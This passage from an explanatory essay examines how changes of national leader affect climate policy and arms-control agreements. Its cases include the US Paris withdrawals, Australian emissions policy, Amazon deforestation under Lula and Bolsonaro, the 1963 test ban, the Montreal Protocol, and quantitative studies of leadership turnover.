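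So the agreement depended on who was president, but it did not require a new president. Obama had already made the mistakes of 2009 and knew the other negotiators, which left him better placed than a newcomer. His limited time in office also gave other governments a reason to settle.

### Leaving twice

The same deadline explains the rush to bring the agreement into force, which required at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions to join. The United States and China joined at the same time in September 2016, and the agreement took effect on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. The Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years to come into force.

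Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that he would withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement. No country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took another year, so the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country rejoined on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The three-year wait no longer applied, and the United States left again on 27 January 2026. That month Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which a country must belong to if it wants to join the Paris Agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

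Critics of Obama argue that an agreement the Senate had approved would have lasted longer. Senate approval might not have helped, though, since the Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties almost unanimously and later presidents still withdrew from both. Avoiding the Senate also let Biden rejoin the Paris Agreement within 30 days of taking office. Obama's domestic climate rules were more fragile. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, and it never took effect. American power plants still cut emissions by more than its 2030 target required by 2019, because gas and renewables kept displacing coal.

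Milkoreit expected the first withdrawal to weaken other countries' commitment. She thought China, the EU, India, Russia and Japan could still form a group with 55% of emissions, though by her figures their emissions add up to only 50%. But no other country left. Russia formally joined in 2019. In September 2020, weeks before the American exit took effect, Xi promised that China would become carbon neutral before 2060, and Japan and South Korea made similar pledges for 2050 the next month.

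The second withdrawal is harder to judge. By the end of 2025 no other government had given notice to leave, although Argentina's had considered it. New targets were due that February, but only 64 countries had submitted theirs by the end of September. Countries were late in the previous round too, when 75 met the end-of-2020 deadline. China's new target was to cut its emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035, which many analysts considered weak. But it covered all greenhouse gases and the whole economy, so China kept that part of its 2023 agreement with Biden's government after the United States had left.

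## How far do elections move climate policy in Australia and Brazil?

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target, so a new government can weaken that target without leaving the agreement. In both Australia and Brazil, governments that wanted more climate action have alternated with governments that wanted less. Most of Australia's emissions come from power stations, industry, transport and farming, which change slowly. Brazil's largest source has long been deforestation, which inspectors can slow within months.

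### Australia: Kyoto and the carbon price

John Howard's conservative coalition of the Liberal and National parties, in power from 1996, got generous terms at Kyoto in 1997. Most developed countries accepted cuts, but Australia could let its emissions average 108% of their 1990 level in 2008–2012. It also won the right to count land clearing in its 1990 baseline. Farmers had cleared far more land in 1990 than they did by 1997, so the baseline was high and the target was easy to meet. Howard's government signed the protocol, but in 2002 he refused to ratify it, arguing that it would eliminate Australian jobs while large developing countries and the United States stayed out. He promised to meet the target anyway.

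Kevin Rudd's Labor Party won the November 2007 election, and Rudd signed the papers ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on 3 December, the day he took office. His predecessor, John Howard, would almost certainly not have done so. But ratification hardly affected emissions, because Australia was already on course to meet its target, largely because Queensland's state government had legislated in 2004 to end large-scale clearing of native vegetation. Rudd's gain was diplomatic, since the United States was now the only large developed country outside the protocol.

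The election made less difference to emissions trading, because Howard had also promised a scheme before he lost. Labor lacked a majority in the Senate, so Rudd needed votes from other parties for his bill. Malcolm Turnbull, then the opposition leader, agreed to a compromise in November 2009. On 1 December the Liberals replaced him with Tony Abbott by a single vote, and the next day the Senate rejected the bill by 41 votes to 33. Two Liberals voted for the bill, and it would have passed with the votes of the five Greens, who opposed it as too weak. Rudd postponed the scheme in April 2010, his popularity fell, and his party replaced him with Julia Gillard in June.

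Gillard told voters before the August election that her government would not introduce a carbon tax. No party won a majority, and she could govern only with the support of the Greens and independents who wanted a price on carbon. From July 2012 large emitters paid A$23 for each tonne they emitted. The carbon price resulted more from the balance of seats in parliament than from Gillard's own plans.

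Abbott won the September 2013 election after promising to abolish the carbon price, and the Senate approved the repeal in July 2014. Marianne O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo, economists at the Australian National University, estimated that the price had cut emissions from electricity by 11 to 17 million tonnes over its two years, or 1 to 2% of national emissions in that period. A longer-lasting price might have achieved more, since companies had little reason to build new plants around a policy that the likely next prime minister had promised to repeal.

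The Senate stopped Abbott from abolishing a state-owned bank that lends to clean energy projects. He kept the national target for renewable electricity, which Howard had introduced in 2001 and Rudd had enlarged, but cut it by about a fifth.

### Australia: targets and actual emissions

In 2015 Abbott's government pledged to cut emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2030. Turnbull, who replaced him as prime minister that year, lost the job in 2018 after a party revolt over energy policy. His successor, Scott Morrison, adopted a goal of net zero emissions by 2050 but did not change the 2030 target.

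Anthony Albanese returned Labor to power in May 2022 and within a month raised Australia's 2030 emissions reduction target to 43%. Parliament wrote it into law that September. The law requires yearly progress reports but sets no penalty for missing the target. In 2023 his government also tightened the limits on emissions from about 200 large industrial sites. The coalition had created those limits but set them so loosely that they had little effect. Labor made them fall by 4.9% a year. In September 2025 Albanese announced a target of 62–70% for 2035. Two months later the Liberals dropped their commitment to net zero, so a new government could change the target again.

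Land use accounts for most of the fall in Australia's emissions since 2005. Including land, emissions fell roughly 28%, from about 610 million tonnes in 2005 to about 440 million in the year to June 2025. Land released more than 80 million tonnes in 2005 but now absorbs more than it releases. Without land, emissions have stayed between about 510 and 550 million tonnes a year since 2005. Official estimates for land are less certain than those for power stations, and statisticians often revise figures for past years.

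It is hard to see the effect of the Kyoto Protocol, the carbon price or its repeal in Australia's emissions figures when land use is excluded. Emissions from power stations have fallen since about 2009, as wind and solar power replaced coal, but rising emissions from transport and from gas production for export offset much of that fall. Coal power continued to decline slowly under prime ministers from both sides of politics.

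### Brazil: the 2004 plan and the fall to 2012

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has used satellites to measure clearing in the Amazon since 1988. Its yearly rate, called Prodes, covers August to July. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) explains that the rate counts areas larger than 6.25 hectares where the original forest cover is completely gone. It leaves out forest that fire or logging has thinned but not destroyed.

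| Year to July | Area cleared (km²) | Year to July | Area cleared (km²) | Year to July | Area cleared (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | 2012 | 4,571 | 2020 | 10,851 |
| 2005 | 19,014 | 2013 | 5,891 | 2021 | 13,038 |
| 2006 | 14,285 | 2014 | 5,012 | 2022 | 11,594 |
| 2007 | 11,651 | 2015 | 6,207 | 2023 | 9,064 |
| 2008 | 12,911 | 2016 | 7,893 | 2024 | 6,518 |
| 2009 | 7,464 | 2017 | 6,947 | 2025 | 5,731 |
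| 2010 | 7,000 | 2018 | 7,536 | 2026 | 3,335 (estimate) |
| 2011 | 6,418 | 2019 | 10,129 | | |

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, of the left-wing Workers' Party, became president of Brazil in January 2003. In March 2004, with clearing of the Amazon close to its record, his government began a plan to control it, run from his chief of staff's office. The plan created large new protected areas and a system called Deter, which uses satellite images to send inspectors frequent alerts. Inspectors had previously relied mainly on yearly maps and tip-offs, and often arrived after the trees were gone. By 2012 the rate of clearing had fallen by 84%.

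Prices may explain much of this. Soares, Fearnside and Sparovek (2026), in *Por que os desmatadores investem em destruir a floresta amazônica*, attribute the fall between 2004 and 2008 mainly to lower prices for farm commodities inside Brazil. The dollar lost about half its value against the Brazilian real, so exporters of beef and soya earned far fewer reais for the same sale. They credit policy for the fall from 2008 to 2012, particularly a stronger version of the plan and a 2008 Central Bank rule that restricted subsidised farm loans for landholders with outstanding environmental fines or in municipalities with a lot of illegal clearing. If their dating is right, about 14,900 of the 23,200 km² fall came in the years when prices were the main cause.

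Inspectors' effect on clearing is difficult to measure because governments send them where clearing is worst. A simple comparison could therefore make inspectors appear to cause clearing. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) avoids this problem by using cloud cover. Deter cannot detect clearing through clouds, so cloudy areas get fewer alerts and fewer inspectors for reasons unrelated to beef prices. If clearing is later higher in those areas, the missing inspectors are the likely cause. Cloudy weather is also wet weather, which affects clearing directly, so the study adjusts for rainfall. It finds that enforcement reduces clearing.

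Climate Policy Initiative's *How better monitoring and law enforcement saved 60000 km2 of the Amazon* studies the same programme and estimates that the new enforcement prevented over 59,500 km² of clearing from 2007 to 2011. Loggers and farmers cleared 41,500 km² in the area studied, 59% less than they would have without the enforcement.

The two accounts are largely compatible. The enforcement estimate compares clearing with what would have happened without enforcement, not with the 2004 level. When commodity prices jumped in 2007 and 2008, enforcement may have prevented clearing from rising. Low prices probably caused most of the fall in clearing in the plan's first years, and enforcement then kept clearing low when farming became more profitable.

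### The rise that began before Bolsonaro

The deforestation rate rose by 65% between 2012 and 2018, under two presidents who were not known for opposing forest protection. Dilma Rousseff, Lula's chosen successor, governed until Congress removed her in 2016, and her vice president, Michel Temer, completed the term. Soares and colleagues attribute the rise to a recovery in commodity prices and a new Forest Code, which Congress passed in 2012 under pressure from large landowners. The code forgave much of the illegal clearing done before July 2008. Rousseff vetoed parts of it, but anyone thinking of clearing land still had reason to hope that a later Congress might forgive them too.

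Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing critic of environmental enforcement, took office in January 2019. The deforestation rate rose by 34% in the year to July 2019, though five of those twelve months fell before his presidency. *A volta do desmatamento* (Pivetta, 2020) recounts that INPE's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, defended the data after Bolsonaro and his ministers questioned it, and lost his job that August. Clearing inside Indigenous lands almost doubled, from 260 km² in 2018 to 497 km² in 2019, and clearing in conservation areas rose by 45%. The legal boundaries had not changed, but people who wanted the land evidently expected less trouble for entering it.

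In late 2019, Climate Policy Initiative's *Brazil Knows What To Do To Fight Deforestation* (2019) warned that a proposed 50% cut in the 2020 budget for monitoring and enforcement could raise clearing by 45%. Clearing rose by 29% over the next two years. In 2021 it reached 13,038 km², the highest since 2006, according to INPE's *Prodes 2022/2023* (2024).

Bolsonaro was not the only cause of the increase in forest clearing. According to Soares and colleagues, the dollar rose by about 40% against the real between 2018 and 2022, which made exports more profitable and would have encouraged clearing under any president. But clearing over the four years to 2022 totalled about 45,600 km², an area larger than Denmark and roughly 15,500 km² more than if clearing had stayed at its 2018 level.

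### What a president controls

Bolsonaro achieved most of this without new laws, because a Brazilian president has direct control over several of the instruments that matter.

| Instrument | Who controls it | Bolsonaro, 2019–2022 | Lula, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and fines | The president, through the environment agency, Ibama | Weaker enforcement; a new hearing stage delayed fines | Many more operations |
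| New protected areas and Indigenous lands | The president, though only Congress can shrink a protected area | No new Indigenous lands recognised | Recognition resumed |
| Amazon Fund | The federal government and foreign donors | Frozen | Reopened on the first day |
| Forest Code and licensing laws | Congress | Forest Code stayed in place | Congress loosened licensing in 2025 |
| Most permits to clear private land | State governments | Varied by state | Varied by state |

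Lula set up the Amazon Fund in 2008. Donors, above all Norway, pay into it according to how far Brazil's emissions from deforestation have fallen below their past average, and Brazil's national development bank spends the money on projects such as monitoring, fire brigades and Indigenous land management. In 2019 Bolsonaro's government abolished the committees that ran the fund, and Norway and Germany stopped paying. The Supreme Court ordered the government to reopen it in November 2022, shortly after Lula narrowly beat Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro would have faced the same order if he had won, but he could not have forced the donors to return. By late 2026 the fund had committed 7.8 billion reais to 160 projects, according to Revista Amazônia's *Amazônia chega à COP31 com o menor desmatamento da história* (2026).

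Brazil's Congress limits what a sympathetic president can do. Conservative and landowning interests have been strong there under Lula. In 2023 it passed a law, over his veto, that restricts Indigenous land claims to land the claimants held in October 1988. In 2025 it passed a bill loosening the rules for environmental permits, then overrode most of his vetoes of parts of it.

State governments also matter. All nine Amazon states have the same president, but in 2025 INPE's first estimates showed clearing up by 25% in Mato Grosso, the centre of soya farming, and down in each of the other eight. The states' influence is clearer in the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon. Owners in much of the Cerrado may legally clear up to 80% of their land, compared with 20% in the Amazon forest, and they get their permits mainly from the states. Clearing in the Cerrado rose to 11,011 km² in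 2023, while the Amazon rate fell by 22%. Cerrado clearing has since halved, to 5,517 km² in 2026.

### The fall since 2023

The change in Amazon deforestation coincided closely with Lula's return to office on 1 January 2023. Compared with a year earlier, Deter satellite alerts of forest clearing rose by about 54% in the last five months of Bolsonaro's term and fell by about 42% in Lula's first seven months. The official rate for 2023 combines the two periods, so it understates how sharply clearing changed after Lula took office.

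INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2025) gives a final deforestation rate for Brazil's Legal Amazon of 6,518 km² for the year to July 2024. INPE's newest release, *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026), estimates 3,335 km² for the year to July 2026, which is 42% below the 2025 rate and the lowest since the series began. The estimate is based on satellite images that cover most of the clearing, and INPE will publish the final rate in the first half of 2027. The final rate was 3.7% above the first estimate for 2024 and 1.1% below it for 2025. The final rate for 2026 would have to be 37% above the estimate to exceed the previous low, set in 2012. Almeida's *Deter 2025/2026* (2026) shows that the area under deforestation alerts also fell by 37% over the same twelve months, to 2,874 km².

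Prices cannot easily explain this fall. The real weakened further against the dollar in 2024, and cattle prices rose steeply late that year. Both should have encouraged clearing, yet the rate fell in 2025 and again in 2026. Soares and colleagues attribute the 2023 drop to more enforcement, but they present this only as a widely held belief, and nobody has yet repeated the cloud study for these years. Still, the evidence that the president mattered is much stronger for 2023 than for 2004, because this time the exchange rate favored clearing.

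The effect on Brazil's emissions was large. The Climate Observatory, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, estimated that the country's total emissions fell by about 17% in 2024, mostly because people cleared less forest. Neither Australia's carbon price nor its repeal had an effect close to that size.

### The 2026 election and what is slower to change

INPE released its record figure on 16 October 2026, nine days before the presidential runoff between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son. Bolsonaro had led the first round by about 47% to 45%, but Lula won the runoff by 51.79% to 48.21% (Xinhua, *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede*, 2026). His new term begins on 5 January 2027. Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, after a late decision to extend voting by two hours caused chaos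 at some polling places (PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, 2026). Lula must again work with a conservative Congress. Because he was re-elected, it will be at least another four years before Brazil finds out how much of the recent fall would survive a hostile president.

In both countries, diplomacy and targets were the easiest things to change. Abbott's government sent no minister to the 2013 UN climate conference, while Albanese's government bid to host the 2026 one. Turkey hosted it instead, with an Australian minister leading the negotiations. Before taking office, Jair Bolsonaro got Brazil to withdraw its offer to host the 2019 conference. In 2020 his government kept Brazil's percentage target for emissions cuts but raised the baseline, which allowed higher emissions. Lula reversed that in 2023 and hosted the 2025 conference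 in Belém, in the Amazon. But neither Abbott nor Bolsonaro took his country out of the UN climate talks, and Bolsonaro stayed in the Paris Agreement after threatening to leave.

Enforcement in the Amazon changed almost as quickly as diplomacy and affected emissions far more. The gains from enforcement are also the easiest to lose, because a president can stop fining people without a vote in Congress. Wind farms keep running after an election, which is one reason Australia's power stations kept getting cleaner under Abbott and Morrison.

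Fossil fuel production has hardly depended on who won. Albanese's government set a new climate target in September 2025 and, the same month, allowed one of Australia's largest gas export projects to run until 2070. In October, weeks before the Belém conference, Ibama allowed the state oil company, Petrobras, to drill an exploratory well off the mouth of the Amazon, a project Lula had backed.

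## Do agreements come without a new leader, and do new leaders often bring none?

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of the three countries had just changed leaders. John F. Kennedy had been president for two and a half years, and Nikita Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been in power longer. Judging whether new leaders bring agreements requires counting cases like this one, and new leaders who reached no agreement, along with the famous successes.

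### The test ban of 1963

By the mid-1950s, fear of radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing a political problem. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Dwight Eisenhower told his National Security Council that May that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. Scientists from both sides then met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a complete ban.

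The Americans and Soviets argued for years about inspections for a test ban. Small underground tests look much like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev thought the visits would be spying, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position". According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), U.S. Air Force analysts made the dispute worse by greatly overestimating the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which seemed to call for more inspections. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Even so, the two sides were close to a deal in the spring of 1960, until Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris.

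Kennedy's arrival did not help at first. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and their messages at the end of it mentioned new efforts on arms control. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. He believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had already proposed two to four. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean insisted he had said eight to ten and pointed out that no interpreter had been present. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

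On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspections. The negotiators finished in ten days, working from a Western draft of August 1962. Eisenhower's government had first suggested a ban of this kind in 1959, before Kennedy became president. The decisive change came from Khrushchev, who had ruled for years and had rejected the same idea several times.

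Besides the fear left by the Cuban missile crisis, China gave Khrushchev a reason to change his mind. China was preparing to test a nuclear bomb and accused the Soviet Union of siding with the Americans against it. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate on fallout. Kennedy hoped the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

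The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy had first won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, an early example of a ratification premium.

### The ozone treaty

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when Ronald Reagan had been US president for more than six years and Margaret Thatcher British prime minister for eight. The protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, a gas that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

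In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Richard Benedick, the chief American ozone negotiator, recalled that this "ozone hole" had not forced governments to act. At the time most scientists considered it an anomaly that their models could not explain, and measurements showed no significant ozone loss over the places where most people live. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that governments had accepted real costs because of an unproven theory.

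Industry had made those costs easier to accept. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 it broke with the rest of the industry and supported an international limit. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that many observers suspected DuPont of trying to create a market it expected to dominate. European producers still resisted, and Benedick's team once found an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker.

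The American position nearly fell apart in early 1987, when Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, and several other officials questioned the science and opposed going beyond a 20% cut. In May Reagan's economic advisers, who had been sceptical at first, calculated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers, but six days later he approved every option that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted.

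The National Security Archive (2024) credits Secretary of State George Shultz as well as the economists, and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives in the administration. Reagan also had little room to refuse. The Senate had just voted 80 to 2 for a cut of at least half, according to a briefing paper that the National Security Archive published, and a court case could have forced the government to restrict CFCs in the United States alone. Most presidents would have preferred a treaty that bound foreign competitors too. Reagan's own choice probably mattered most for the size of the cut.

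The European Community wanted limits on production, while the United States and its allies wanted a ban on CFCs in spray cans. The compromise froze production and consumption at their 1986 levels and then halved them by 1999. It left out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do less damage to the ozone layer and which the industry planned to sell as substitutes.

Britain changed its position after the signing without a change of leader. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists showed that CFCs had already thinned the ozone layer over the northern hemisphere. DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs three weeks after refusing to do so (NJIT, *Additional Dates of Interest*). That October the British government called for a worldwide cut of at least 85%, according to Hansard (1988), the parliamentary record. In March 1989 European ministers called for the same cut and for a complete phase-out by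 the end of the century (Hansard (1989)). Britain's main producer, ICI, had meanwhile bet on ozone-safe substitutes and was urging the government to switch early. Thatcher, a chemistry graduate, took up the cause, though she had also led the government when it resisted.

### Withdrawals without a treaty

On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, take similar weapons off its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He challenged the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. By the end of the next day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced comparable steps on 5 October. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calculates that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction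 in so short a time in the country's history.

Bush was in a hurry because the Soviet Union was breaking up. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across republics that were declaring independence. A treaty would have taken years. Bush relied on a small team that excluded the State Department until the last moment, and Koch notes that Moscow and the closest American allies heard of the plan only hours ahead. A small group of defence and foreign ministry officials wrote the Soviet reply. Moscow's reasons were close to Washington's, according to Sokov and Potter.

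Neither Bush nor Gorbachev was a new leader in 1991, but an earlier leadership change had helped. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years before. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 therefore contributed to an agreement in 1991, a link that a test would miss if it looked only for agreements soon after a leadership change. By then, though, the policy no longer depended on him. Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, answered with his own the next day.

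The drawback of this speed was that either side could reverse its steps without breaking a treaty. Civilian officials at the Pentagon also kept many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010.

### Andropov and Chernenko

Yuri Andropov succeeded Leonid Brezhnev in November 1982, and Konstantin Chernenko succeeded Andropov in February 1984. Each ruled for little more than a year, and both were seriously ill.

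Andropov did improve the Soviet offer on medium-range missiles. Within weeks of taking power, he proposed to keep only 162 SS-20s facing Western Europe, as many missiles as Britain and France had. In October 1983, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, he offered to cut the 243 then in place to about 140 if NATO cancelled its own deployment. With three warheads each, the remaining missiles would still have carried about 420 warheads, and the United States would have had no missiles of that class in Europe.

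Andropov had threatened to leave the talks if West Germany accepted the American missiles. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* explains that when the West German parliament voted to accept them in November, Soviet negotiators had to walk out or lose credibility. It describes the walkout as a sign of paralysis in the Kremlin. Under Chernenko, Moscow scorned each American initiative, including a proposed ban on producing chemical weapons. Both men came from Brezhnev's Politburo and kept his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. In terms of Jones and Olken's model, they resembled Brezhnev so closely that changing the leader could change little.

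The talks that Gromyko had agreed to under Chernenko opened on 12 March 1985, the day after the party elected Gorbachev. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) says the timing was presumably a coincidence.

### Carter's deep cuts

Jimmy Carter had much more freedom to change policy, and he used it quickly. In November 1974 Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had met in Vladivostok and agreed to limit each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers. Two months after his inauguration, Carter sent his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with a proposal to lower the limit to between 1,800 and 2,000 and to halve the number of the largest Soviet missiles. Vance's fallback was to sign what the two sides had already settled and postpone the disputes over cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber.

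Moscow rejected both plans. This should not have surprised Washington, because the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had told Vance on 21 March that neither offered a real basis for agreement. He thought the deep cuts were even worse than the fallback, according to his record of the conversation in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1977). Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, had also warned Vance that "this bird won't fly", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011).

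Brezhnev had staked his prestige on the Vladivostok agreement, and Soviet leaders saw Carter's plan as a repudiation of it. Carter said instead that the Soviets were not ready for such a radical change from the past (*Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders*, The American Presidency Project, 1977). Both explanations can hold, since the Soviets would have found the proposal hard to accept from any president, and harder from one who was setting aside his predecessor's deal.

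The SALT II treaty that Carter signed two years later was much closer to the limits Ford had negotiated at Vladivostok. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* noted that it would let the Pentagon add weapons, while Moscow would have to scrap about 300. Had Ford won the 1976 election, which he lost narrowly, he would still have had to settle the disputes over the Backfire and cruise missiles. But he would have had no reason to reopen his own limits, so a treaty might well have come sooner.

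### Iran's two leaders

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Iran's Supreme Leader has the final say on nuclear policy, and Ali Khamenei had held that office since 1989. The president, however, was new. Hassan Rouhani took office in August 2013 after campaigning for a settlement with the West, and he accepted an interim agreement that November.

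American and Iranian officials met secretly through Oman before Rouhani's election. Lower-level contacts began in 2011 and 2012, according to Al-Monitor (2015). In March 2013, while Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was still Iran's president, Deputy Secretary of State William Burns led the American side at a meeting in Muscat. WBUR (2013) reported that the Americans made modest progress and understood that the Iranians had some authority from Khamenei to negotiate. Khamenei's office then stopped the talks until after the June election. Ali Akbar Salehi, the foreign minister at the time, said he told Rouhani about the channel only after the vote and advised him to speed it up.

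Salehi's account needs some care because he gave it in 2015, when he was working for Rouhani. The Washington Institute argues that Rouhani's team had by then begun to stress Khamenei's role to protect itself from critics who called it naive for trusting Washington. But American officials had already described the March meeting in 2013, so the basic sequence is sound.

The talks sped up under Rouhani. Negotiators met in secret twice soon after he took office and twice more in October, according to The National. Sanctions were shrinking Iran's economy, and Good Morning America reported that Rouhani had a mandate from the clerical leadership to seek sanctions relief. Khamenei could have given another president the same mandate, but a hardliner might have moved more slowly and would have had more trouble persuading Western governments that Iran was serious. Rouhani's election probably affected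 the pace of the talks more than the decision to hold them.

### The cases side by side

In the table, a leader counts as new if he took office no more than a year before the move that produced an agreement or the attempt that failed.

| | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **New leader** | INF Treaty, 1987 (Gorbachev made his first offer within a year); Iran deal, 2015 (new president, same Supreme Leader) | Test-ban talks, 1961 (Kennedy); deep cuts, 1977 (Carter); missile talks, 1982–85 (Andropov and Chernenko) |
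| **No new leader** | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963; Montreal Protocol, 1987; nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Test-ban talks, 1960 (Eisenhower and Khrushchev); Johnson's cancelled summit, 1968 |

These cases are only illustrations, so the number in each box doesn't show how common that combination is. The bottom right box could grow almost indefinitely, since rivals sign nothing in most years. If the limit were three years instead of one, Kennedy's treaty and Bush's withdrawals would both move to the top row.

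Even so, some conditions recur. In each agreement at least one side had a pressing reason to settle: fear after the Cuban missile crisis, the prospect of American restrictions on CFCs, the break-up of the Soviet Union, or sanctions. Negotiators could usually build on earlier work, such as the 1962 draft of the test ban or the meetings in Oman. They also left out whatever they could not settle. The test ban omitted underground explosions, and the INF Treaty omitted missile defence in space. But these conditions do not guarantee an agreement. Eisenhower and Khrushchev had a nearly finished deal in 1960 and had already set aside small underground tests, yet they never concluded it.

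New leaders seem more willing to reconsider what their predecessors had settled. Gorbachev dropped demands that had blocked a treaty, while Carter reopened terms that Moscow had already accepted. Leaders who stay in office can also reverse themselves, as Khrushchev did on the limited test ban and Thatcher's government did on CFCs. Both could point to something that had changed since their earlier refusal, whereas the only change Carter's officials could point to in Moscow in March 1977 was the new president.

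## What happens on average when leaders change?

Jimmy Carter's arrival in 1977 set back an arms treaty, while Mikhail Gorbachev's in 1985 led to one. A few famous cases can't show which result is more common, so political scientists have also counted ordinary successions. Many use Ashley Leeds and Michaela Mattes's CHISOLS (Change in Source of Leader Support) dataset. It covers 2,412 leaders from 1919 to 2008, in all 169 countries with more than 500,000 people, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016).

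Leeds and Mattes reason that leaders pursue the foreign policy that suits the groups keeping them in office. Policy should therefore change most when a new leader relies on a different support coalition. CHISOLS records whether each new leader does. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, explains that the coalition changes in a democracy when the new leader comes from a different party, and in an autocracy when one ruling clique or regime replaces another. A handover within the same junta or royal family therefore doesn't count. About half of all leadership changes also change the coalition.

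By these rules, Richard Nixon, Carter, Willy Brandt and Menachem Begin all brought in new coalitions, while Hubert Humphrey would not have if he had succeeded Lyndon Johnson. Gorbachev is one of the strongest examples of an individual leader's influence, but he should not count either, because the Communist Party stayed in power and chose him itself. The studies below that rely on CHISOLS are good at detecting a change in the interests a leader represents, but they can miss a leader who disagrees with his own side.

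### What changes with the coalition

Votes in the United Nations General Assembly are convenient for studying changes in foreign policy because all members vote every year and a government can usually switch its vote without asking its legislature. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found that a country's voting changed when its leader's support coalition changed, especially in non-democracies.

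That result shows how much voting changes, but not whether the country moves towards its rivals or away from them. Dreher and Jensen, in *Country or leader?*, studied the direction of change from 1985 to 2008. Governments with new rulers supported the United States more often on important votes, but not consistently on the rest. They conclude that the new rulers were most likely seeking material gain. If so, a new leader may be unusually open to a bargain, provided the other side has something to offer.

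Another study of UN voting, *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations*, tests the old argument that a state's circumstances matter more than its leader. It examines whether security threats, economic dependence or the influence of other states outweigh a change of coalition. Many of these pressures were associated with more consistent voting, but they hardly weakened the effect of a new coalition. A UN vote has few direct consequences, though, and governments may feel much less free to change position on their own missiles.

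A new leader can also change how other countries behave. *Stability or Change?* finds that, between 2009 and 2024, 169 states voted with the United States less under Donald Trump and more under Joe Biden. This was true of both Western and non-Western states. But the period contains only two changes of president, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine happened during Biden's term. The large number of states doesn't help separate the president's effect from the war's.

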